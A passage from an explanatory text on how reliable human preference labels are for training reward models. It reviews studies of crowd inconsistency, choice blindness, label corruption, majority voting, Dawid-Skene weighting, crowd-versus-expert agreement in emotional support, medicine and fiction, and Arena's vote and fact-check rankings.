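The researchers' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. One labeller gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs are a small sample, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

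Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether labellers' inconsistency affects the final verdict. They measured how much each labeller's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. A low score meant that the person rated prompts on one theme similarly. Labellers with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. The researchers report that removing the inconsistent labellers flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

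Averaging everyone's ratings lowered the estimate of harm here because the less consistent labellers were also more permissive. This matters because developers often assume that unstable labels cancel out. However, a labeller who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones on the same theme will give varied ratings, and so may look inconsistent on this measure.

The 18.6% figure also needs careful interpretation. In simulations with panels of five, the researchers counted 17 flipped prompts with only consistent labellers and 11 with only inconsistent ones. Some borderline verdicts would probably flip with any change of panel. The study had no gold label for harm, so it cannot show that the new verdicts were better. The researchers also did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

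It is still worth measuring whether labellers make the same choice when they see an item again. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Repeated items can expose people who answer at random, but not those who are consistently mistaken, because a labeller who always trusts a confident tone will make the same choice every time.

### Choices that labellers did not notice had changed

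Wu tested stability differently, using a technique from psychological research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for another. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. On some trials, the next page showed the response they had selected and asked them to justify it. On four trials per person, Wu secretly substituted the other response under the same heading.

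The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. That is close to the 87% in the original experiment, which used photographs of faces. Thirty-nine of the 50 workers missed all four swaps. In one trial, a worker had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus as a bright morning "star". The response swapped in for it called Lucifer itself a planet, and the worker praised that response for its "specific and accurate information".

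Only 42 of the justifications clearly referred to the swapped response. Another 69 matched the response the worker had originally chosen, which suggests some memory of it, and 71 were too vague to match either. Language models sorted the justifications, with some manual checking. Some workers may also have noticed a swap and decided not to complain, since 40% showed at least some awareness of the manipulation during or after the task.

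The 91% is therefore not the share of preference labels that are wrong, because real labelling platforms do not swap choices, and many keep both responses on the screen, while this page displayed only one. The experiment is better evidence about whether explanations can be used to check quality. When workers missed a swap, their justifications were similar in length and timing to those they gave for their real choices, so a reviewer could not have used length or timing to tell the two apart.

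### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

In the same paper, Wu tested how corrupted labels affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Wu trained a model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion, then tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The small model's accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it scored the preferred response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu estimates that the small model's gap halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 32.6% were wrong.

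Suppose labellers prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between their scores is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If someone swaps 20% of the labels at random, A wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the gap roughly halves to ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05. A still has the higher score, so accuracy is unchanged, and a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal.

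Which pairs were mislabelled mattered as much as how many. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left the signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu suggests that labels on close calls are also the most open to outside influence, but the evidence comes from tests on language models, because Wu did not record how strongly the human participants preferred their choices.

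Wu then used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selections with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. With half the training labels swapped, selection did no better than a random pick. Yet the scores from the model trained on those labels kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so they gave no sign of the failure.

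Real projects should not treat these thresholds as safety margins. The swaps added to errors already in the data, which Wu puts at 10% to 15%. That estimate may be too low, because if researchers and crowd workers were equally accurate and erred independently, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time. The reward models were also small by current standards, and larger ones may tolerate more errors. Above all, Wu's unaltered labels were themselves crowd judgements, so the experiment could show how much of the crowd's signal survived the swaps but not whether the crowd was right.

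Randomly swapping labels weakens a preference but doesn't reverse it, as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. Persuasive wrong answers can reverse it, because they lead labellers to make the same mistake.

### When more votes make a label worse

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take the majority. The case for it rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more people vote. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches zero.

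With five voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

In an invented set of preference labels, each labeller has a 0.7 chance of choosing the correct response on 80% of pairs. The other 20% contain a persuasive wrong answer, which lowers the chance to 0.35. The table shows the effect of taking five independent votes.

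| Pairs | Share of all pairs | One vote correct | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| With a persuasive wrong answer | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 63% | 72% |

By paying for five times as many labels, the developer has raised overall accuracy by nearly nine percentage points but made the labels on the persuasive pairs worse. Out of 1,000 pairs, the number of wrong labels falls from 370 to about 283, while the number caused by persuasive wrong answers rises from 130 to about 153, more than half the remaining errors.

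Adding voters would not fix this. With 101 votes per pair, the majority would be right on nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong on nearly all the persuasive ones, so its overall accuracy would level off at about 80%. A developer who knew only that the average labeller was right 63% of the time, and assumed the same chance on every pair, would expect the majority to be right more than 99% of the time.

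The effect carries over into training if the persuasive wrong answers share recognisable features, such as a confident tone, because the reward model can then learn how labellers respond to those features. With one vote per pair, the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's approaches ln(0.35 / 0.65), or about −0.62, so the wrong answer scores higher. With majority labels, the difference approaches ln(0.235 / 0.765), or about −1.18, so voting nearly doubles the wrong answer's lead. If the features were not recognisable, the reward model would not separate the two groups of pairs and might still score correct answers higher on average.

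In OpenAI's summarisation project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right, and labellers erred independently and equally often on every pair, agreement should have risen to about 81%. The shortfall may reflect errors that labellers shared, but mistakes by the researchers would also lower the figure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more pairs.

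### Weighting labellers by their reliability

Majority voting counts every labeller equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each labeller's reliability and weights the votes accordingly. It needs no gold labels. Suppose several people judge whether each of a set of responses is correct. The method then works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each response as a provisional answer.
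2. Compare each labeller's votes with the provisional answers. Record how often the labeller accepts responses that count as correct and how often the labeller rejects those that count as wrong.
3. Calculate what share of all responses counts as correct.
4. For each response, multiply this share by the probability that each labeller would have voted as they did if the response were correct. Do the same on the assumption that it is wrong. The relative size of the two products gives the probability that the response is correct.
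5. Put these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the figures stop changing.

If a labeller is equally accurate on correct and wrong responses, with accuracy a, each of their votes has a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). This weight is 2.20 for a labeller who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time. Where correct and wrong responses are equally common, one 90% labeller can therefore outvote five 60% labellers. Weighting votes this way clearly improves on majority voting when a few good labellers work among many careless ones.

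Agreement can be badly misleading when most labellers make the same mistake. Suppose four crowd workers and one expert judge 100 responses, of which 50 are correct, 30 are obviously wrong and 20 are wrong but persuasive. The expert judges them all correctly. The four crowd workers agree with one another on all 100, but they are right about only 80 because they all accept the persuasive wrong answers.

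The majority verdict then counts 70 responses as correct. The expert has rejected 20 of these, so step 2 estimates that the expert recognises only 71% of correct responses. It rates the crowd workers as perfect. Step 4 gives their votes even more weight, which leaves the provisional answers unchanged, and the calculation ends. The crowd workers' actual false positive rate is 40%, and the expert's is zero.

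This happens because multiplying the probabilities in step 4 assumes that labellers' errors are independent given the correct answer. Four people who erred independently would almost never make the same 20 mistakes, so their agreement looks like strong evidence that they are right. The developer could correct the estimates by setting the correct labels in advance for some of the persuasive wrong answers. The crowd workers' mistakes on those gold-labelled items would then count against them.

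### A crowd that matched an expert

Labellers can avoid shared errors. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to identify hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They recruited eight proficient German speakers through Prolific and kept six after a qualification test. Between three and six workers labelled each comment in the test set, and the majority verdict became the gold label.

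An expert in the subject checked these gold labels by labelling 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% (78 of 81) on comments where the crowd had been unanimous and 71.8% (28 of 39) where it had been split.

The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another (average kappa 0.65 versus 0.47). One would expect this if the workers understood the task as the expert did but made separate mistakes. Voting removes many such mistakes. When Hakimi and colleagues evaluated their hate-speech classifiers using the Dawid-Skene method instead of majority voting, their main comparison between human and AI labels came out the same way.

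Unanimous agreement was a good sign that labellers were right about these comments, but it would be a poor sign when one of the answers is wrong but persuasive. In the invented example, when all five labellers agree about such a pair, they are right only about 4% of the time.

Several features of the German task favoured the crowd. The workers could usually judge a comment from its text and the written guidelines, without looking up facts. They lived in Germany, and nobody had trained a model to write comments that would win their approval. They also answered two narrow questions, one about whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and one about whether it portrayed them negatively. In an earlier pilot, ten other workers had answered a single broad question and barely agreed beyond chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for larger groups) of 0.175.

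The check used only one expert and 120 comments, and what counts as hostility is partly a matter of interpretation. It supports majority voting for this task, but it doesn't show that a crowd could judge whether a drug dose is correct.

Voting would not remove some of the errors made by the language models in the same project. Hakimi and colleagues had two models label the comments in four set-ups. In every set-up, the models marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. People often disagreed about these comments, so their labels are an uncertain standard. But the expert's labels suggest that at least one model marked comments as hostile too often. The expert and this model disagreed on 29 of the 120 comments, and in 26 of those cases only the model had marked the comment as hostile.

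## Do experts judge responses better than crowds?

A small crowd of German speakers matched an expert in judging hostile TikTok comments, but that task required fluent German and clear guidelines more than specialist knowledge. On other subjects, experts and lay people often disagree about the same response. The expert may know something that would change the lay person's mind, or the two may want different things from a response, which no fact would settle. Hiring experts corrects a lack of knowledge, but when the two groups want different things, it only replaces one group's preferences with the other's.

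A gold label from outside the study's own experts can distinguish between these explanations. Medical studies can often use one, because a diagnosis is right or wrong. Studies of emotional support and fiction have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how much the experts agree with one another and what the recipient thought.

### Emotional support

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three experts with crowd workers on 200 text conversations in which one side describes a problem and a person replies with support. All three experts co-wrote the paper: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions. The 21 questions included how far a reply validated the other side's emotions and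 whether it gave unsolicited advice. Between one and eleven crowd workers had answered the same questions about each conversation.

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a near miss on a rating scale as partial agreement. The median kappa across the questions was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' middle rating. (The paper's discussion gives the crowd's figure as 0.20, but its results for the separate questions support 0.33.) The crowd's average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions.

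Experts and crowd workers sometimes read a reply in opposite ways. In one set of conversations, Prolific participants tried to comfort a simulated partner who had a problem at work. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the partner's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. But these conversations had a median of three crowd workers each, and one misreading was enough for a conversation to count toward the 48%. If three workers judge independently and each has a 20% chance of misreading a dismissive reply, at least one of them will do so 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the 48% is compatible with four in five workers avoiding the mistake. Even so, the crowd's ratings of dismissiveness barely agreed with the experts' (kappa 0.12).

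One reply included the words "we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated the partner's trouble as something that happens to everyone. Four crowd workers each put it in a different category: validating, encouraging the partner to say more, showing understanding, and dismissive.

Training in communication may explain that disagreement, but it can't easily explain the whole gap. Anyone can see whether a reply contains practical advice. Yet the experts' ratings of practical support agreed with one another at kappas of 0.69 to 0.81, while the crowd's agreed with the experts' at only 0.34. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers may have made less effort or given people credit for meaning well.

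Brief training did not bring crowd workers up to the experts' level either. Eight Upwork workers received up to an hour of training, with feedback, before rating replies to Reddit posts. On whether a reply explored the writer's experiences and feelings, their agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.51, while pairs of experts reached 0.74 to 0.84. However, only one worker rated each reply, so the 0.51 compares a single worker's rating with the median of three experts' ratings.

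In another collection, the people who had described their problems also reported how the replies made them feel. On six questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with these reports more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The crowd therefore gave better labels than the experts if a label should record whether a reply comforted its reader. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may explain part of this advantage, since both the crowd and the recipients may have rated replies generously. But the experts were also applying theories of good communication, and a reply can follow those theories without comforting the recipient.

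Comfort is only part of good support, since a reply can also make people feel better by agreeing that everyone else is to blame. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguished three things a supportive response can do: soothe the user by naming and calming their feelings, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorse the user's account of who is at fault and why. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instruction, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist.

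Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of these responses without knowing which instruction had produced them. Then 94 US adults from Prolific rated 90 responses, including the same 60, using an adapted version of the experts' questionnaire. About three of them rated each response. The table shows how closely the raters agreed. The figures are weighted kappas, except in the lay–lay column, which uses a related measure, the intraclass correlation.

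| Behaviour | Two experts | Two lay raters | Lay average and expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Individual lay raters agreed poorly about everything and hardly at all about endorsement. Averaging their ratings improved agreement a lot, because it cancels some of their individual quirks. On endorsement, the lay average matched the expert average about as well as one expert matched the other. The experts' agreement of 0.40 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), so even clinical training didn't produce a firm shared standard for this behaviour.

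Chi and colleagues then tested lay raters on 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. A majority of the raters found 18 of them, or 60%, with a confidence interval from 42% to 75%. Where both experts saw no endorsement, the majority agreed in 86% of cases. For soothing, the majority found 86% of the instances but also reported it in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none. The 60% can't be compared with an expert score, because the test used only instances on which the two experts agreed. Given how often these two disagreed about endorsement, a third expert might also have missed some of the 30.

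Lay raters also judged how helpful each response was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The friend's responses contained more endorsement and less reframing than the therapist's, but the scores were almost equal, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Preference labels based on such ratings would therefore give a reward model very little information about endorsement. The lay raters weren't necessarily wrong, since the experts coded behaviours instead of choosing a favourite and might also have found the two kinds of response equally helpful. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be the right response to someone who has suffered an injustice. Recognising endorsement is a skill that clinicians practise, but how much of it a user should get is partly a question of values.

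Both projects found that language models came closer to the experts than the lay raters did. After seeing three expert-scored examples from each collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a median kappa of 0.60 with Kumar and colleagues' experts. Chi and colleagues' two judge models reached 0.63 to 0.72 with their experts' average. This suggests that much of the experts' judgment can be written down as instructions and examples, which a crowd might also be able to follow with enough time and pay.

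### Medical advice

Medical questions more often have a correct answer, so a comparison can measure accuracy as well as agreement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which lay people and physicians made diagnoses with the help of a language model's explanations. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when the model was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

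If the model is right with probability q, and the gains and losses are measured from the same baseline, these figures imply that explanations help lay people on average only when 13q is greater than 21(1 − q). The model must therefore be right more than about 62% of the time. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, lay people would do better without the explanation. The participants were making diagnoses, so the results don't give a false positive rate for preference labels. But a labeller reading a persuasive wrong answer is in much the same position, and the physicians' results are good evidence that medical knowledge protects against being misled.

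Lay people also tend to trust inaccurate medical advice when they read it as patients would. In one experiment, 300 people without medical expertise rated answers to health questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and the rest by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy to provide the gold label. The participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice, even when it was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary medical care.

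The participants' ratings had some value, since the model's accurate answers did better against the doctors' answers than its inaccurate ones did. But a developer who used such ratings as training labels would have no reason to prefer a doctor's answer to an inaccurate one from the model. The participants clearly erred for lack of knowledge, because nobody who asks about a symptom wants the wrong answer. Medical training did not remove every bias, though, as experts rated the model's answers higher when they did not know the source.

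### Fiction

Fiction has no equivalent of a correct diagnosis. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and language models to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing the source of either, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 expert readers were writers from leading US programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. They had also written the human excerpts, but never judged their own. The 516 lay readers were college-educated people recruited through Prolific.

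In one part of the study, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers. In the other, they first trained a ChatGPT model on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpts from | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
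| Instructions only | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Training on the author's works | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Training on the author's works | Better written | 58% | 70% |

For the models that had only instructions, these percentages come from the paper's odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The trained writers' odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13. Its square root is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 mean that they chose the AI excerpt in about 27% of comparisons, despite a strong preference for human work. Misreading 0.13 as ordinary odds would give a share of only about one in nine.

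The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. For the models that had only instructions, the writers' kappas were 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality, against 0.10 and 0.08 for the general readers. The writers' labels were therefore more reliable for predicting what another writer would choose, but people who have studied in similar programmes may have learned to like similar things. The general readers' low agreement may reflect the variety of tastes in a wider public rather than mistakes that more training should correct.

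Part of the difference was that the writers tended to reject excerpts that a detection program identified as AI-written, while general readers were much less sensitive to whatever the program was detecting. Features such as the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect among the writers. After the AI models were trained on an author's works, the program flagged only 3% of their excerpts, down from 97%, and the writers preferred the AI versions too. The expert preference for human writing that Chakrabarty and colleagues had found therefore depended on traits of particular models.

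Readers need some experience to recognise a cliché, so knowledge matters in judging fiction too. But a reader who learns that a phrase is worn out may still enjoy it, whereas a patient who learns that a dose is dangerous will no longer want it. Who should judge fiction therefore depends on whom the developer wants to please. A tool for professional novelists needs labels from people like them. For a chatbot that writes bedtime stories, the general readers' choices are better evidence than those of 28 MFA-trained writers.

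### Millions of votes from the public

The largest public source of lay judgements is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A user enters any prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with one score per model rather than per response, and publishes a ranking. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

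Arena's voters differ from hired crowd workers. They ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted, but people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Nobody pays them to be careful or tests their knowledge. The site's founders expected many of them to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models.

The founders also compared the votes with expert judgements in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They randomly selected 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Two experts judged each pair without seeing the models' names and checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per pair. The experts were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, and the researchers did not match them to prompts by subject, so their advantage over the voters was mainly time and care. The table shows how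 often experts and voters agreed.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voter and expert 1 | Voter and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They put the gap between voters and experts at 5 to 10 percentage points and attributed it mostly to voters overlooking factual errors. The table suggests the gap varies more than that. Against Llama, the two experts agreed with each other about 14 points more often, on average, than with the voters. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference was only about one point, and the voters agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

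High agreement was also easy to reach because GPT-4 Turbo was the much stronger model. It won 81.2% of the Llama contests according to the voters and 89.4% according to the first expert. Two people who chose independently at those rates, without reading the responses, would agree on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75% of pairs. The voters and the first expert agreed on 72.8%. The same calculation for the two experts gives 79%, but they actually agreed on 89.8%. The calculation ignores ties, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the voters and the first expert shared little beyond the view that GPT-4 Turbo was usually better.

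That is often enough for ranking models, since the stronger model only has to win more often. But for a reward model to learn why one response is better, the label has to be right for each pair, including those in which the stronger model made a mistake.

A model can also rank high for reasons other than the voters' judgement. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million contests and found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest of their scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, even if every voter judges perfectly. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena and so competes with the companies they criticise.

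Singh and colleagues also found that companies could train models to do well on Arena in particular. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena-style prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes the same risk, that models become tuned to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

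### Correcting votes for style and accuracy

Arena has tried to correct for the effect of style on votes while keeping the same voters. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for features such as length, as *Search Arena* did in its analysis of citations. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer responses and wins 58% of the votes because of their length. The formula would normally give that model a higher score, but a term for length accounts for the advantage, so the two models score equally.

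Like any length penalty, the correction can reduce the credit given to responses that are longer because they are better. It also doesn't adjust for mistakes, so if two responses have the same length and formatting, a vote for the wrong one still counts in full.

In 2026 Arena therefore added a ranking that measures errors directly. Arena acknowledges that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not reflect whether a response is correct. For a random sample of contests, its system splits each response into separate claims and keeps those that a web search could confirm or refute. AI search agents, not human experts, then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified answers. The average for each response gives a result for the contest:

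factual result for A = sigmoid((t(A) − t(B)) / T)

Here t(A) and t(B) are the average probabilities that the claims in each response are true, and T is a constant that sets how much the gap between them counts. If only one response makes checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true overall and loses when they are false. This measure therefore doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer.

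Arena then fits the model scores to both kinds of result by minimising (1 − w) times the penalty for mispredicted votes plus w times the penalty for mispredicted factual results. The default weight, w, is 25%. The ranking depends only on votes when w is 0%, and only on the fact checks when w is 100%.

Arena applied this to more than two million claims. In ordinary text conversations, responses averaged about five checkable claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, a response with five claims would be entirely correct 0.87⁵ ≈ 50% of the time. Errors probably cluster in harder questions, so the actual share is likely higher, but voters must still see false claims often.

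The votes had only a weak positive correlation with the fact checks. Most of the models that voters liked best fell as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady, and recent models from Meta and Baidu dropped sharply. This is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. It is weaker evidence that errors fooled the voters, because they also have good reason to reject a response that makes no false claims but is useless, such as a refusal.

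Averaging the claims also makes some serious errors look small. A response with nine true remarks about baking and one false claim about the size of the tin would average about 0.9, against 1.0 for a short, correct answer. If the question was about the size of the tin, the longer response answered it wrongly. The average hides this because it gives every claim the same weight, while an expert would see which claim matters.

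### A rival's audit of the votes

Surge AI, a company that sells expert labels, is much harsher about Arena's voters. It claims to have analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters skim for about two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis over accuracy. The company does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, what qualifications the reviewers had or how often they agreed with one another. It also gives no data to support the two-second figure.

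If every vote named a winner, picking winners by coin toss would produce disagreement on 50% of pairs, so Surge's figure, taken literally, means the votes carried no information about what its reviewers would choose. Chiang and colleagues' experts disagreed with voters on only 17% to 27% of pairs. The two results could both be accurate if Surge chose closer contests, since Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models. Surge may also have counted ties as disagreements or picked votes that looked doubtful. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing Surge's method, and Surge has a commercial interest in the one that most discredits the votes.

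In one of two votes that Surge describes, the winning response named the wrong moment in *The Wizard of Oz* for a line of Dorothy's. In the other, it claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Voters could have caught both errors without any expertise, by watching a clip of the film and calculating the areas. The examples therefore support Surge's complaint that voters don't check, but do little to support its case that developers need experts.

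Arena's explanation of its factual ranking is relevant to the dispute, though it is not a reply to Surge. Arena agrees that a stylish response can hide errors, and argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. It defends the votes instead as evidence of whether a response deals with what the user asked.

### When expertise helps

These comparisons support Coyne's view that expertise matters most where the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In medicine, a fluent explanation of the wrong diagnosis lowered lay people's accuracy and left physicians' accuracy unchanged. For fiction, experts' preferences are more consistent, but that is useful only if they are the preferences the developer wants. Emotional support lies between the two, because clinical raters can identify behaviour that lay people miss, but the person who asked for support may be the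 better judge of whether it helped.

Catching many factual errors takes careful checking more than expertise. The Berkeley students found mistakes that voters had overlooked, although they weren't chosen for their knowledge of each subject. In the cake pan example, a crowd worker with a calculator and an incentive to use it would do as well as a pastry chef and be much easier to hire. Experts are useful when a lay person with time and a search engine still couldn't finish the check, because the sources conflict, the terms are unfamiliar or the error is an omission. The expert's knowledge must also match the question, since a cardiologist may be little better than a careful lay reader at judging an answer about tax law.

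An average over all prompts can hide the value of experts, because almost everyone chooses the better response when the difference is plain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crowd is right on 95% of such easy pairs and experts on 98%. Sending 1,000 of these pairs to experts adds only 30 correct labels. If the crowd is right on 60% of specialised questions and experts on 85%, sending 1,000 of those pairs to experts adds 250. A developer whose prompts are mostly easy could therefore find almost no overall difference between the groups and still have many wrong labels on the few questions about medicine or law.

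On the hardest questions, experts disagree too, and the benefit of using them shrinks again. Chi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On soothing, kappa was 0.80 between the two experts, well above the 0.53 between the lay and expert averages. On endorsement, the corresponding figures were 0.40 and 0.41. One clinical rater was still a better choice for endorsement than one lay rater, because the lay raters agreed so little among themselves. But a developer who hired only one expert would get endorsement labels that another expert might well reverse.

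## Where do experts fail as well?

Like the two clinical raters who disagreed about endorsement, other professionals disagree about spreadsheets, slide decks and business plans, sometimes because one of them has missed something and sometimes because they want different things from the work.

### An hour for each comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from professional work in 44 occupations. The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Other experts from the same occupation then compared finished pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, a comparison took more than an hour on average.

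Even with professional experience and an hour of reading, two GDPval experts agreed only 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers, whom OpenAI had not chosen for subject knowledge. This doesn't necessarily mean the labellers were as good at judging, because they compared chatbot responses, while the experts compared work that takes a professional about seven hours.

If every pair had one correct choice and the experts erred independently, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time. But many pairs probably had no single correct choice. The experts often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. Two accountants could notice the same wrong total in one spreadsheet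 and the same ugly layout in the other, and still choose differently, though a client who needs the total would have good reason to prefer the spreadsheet that gets it right. The agreement rate alone can't separate missed errors from different priorities, but comparing the detailed reasons the experts wrote for their choices on the split pairs would help.

OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, which partly averaged out individual experts' quirks in its ranking. A developer who buys only one expert label per pair can't average them out this way. If GDPval is representative, a second expert would disagree with nearly three in ten of those labels.

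### The same expert, three months later

Experts don't always agree with themselves either. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. Three were researchers in language processing and six worked in the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years' experience. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one.

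The researchers don't state how many scores they compared. All three shares are exact multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. The 37.5% is also less alarming than it looks, because no score moved by more than a point.

Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement among experts often reflects legitimate differences in professional judgement. That is plausible when an engineer and an investor weigh the same proposal differently, but it explains less well why one expert would change a score. An expert who had become stricter or more generous would mostly have moved scores in one direction. Scores moved in both directions, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency, though with so few experts it could also come from several people changing their standards in different ways.

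Some of the six scoring criteria also have better and worse answers, though innovativeness leaves more room for taste. Competitive advantage depends partly on whether a rival already sells the product, so an expert who overlooks the rival has made a mistake.

The researchers also asked the experts to write down their scoring criteria. They then used model editing, a technique that changes a small part of a model, to make Llama 3.1 8B imitate each expert. Given only the expert's professional background and some scored examples, the edited model matched between 20% and 39% of an expert's scores. Adding the expert's written criteria lowered that share for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one.

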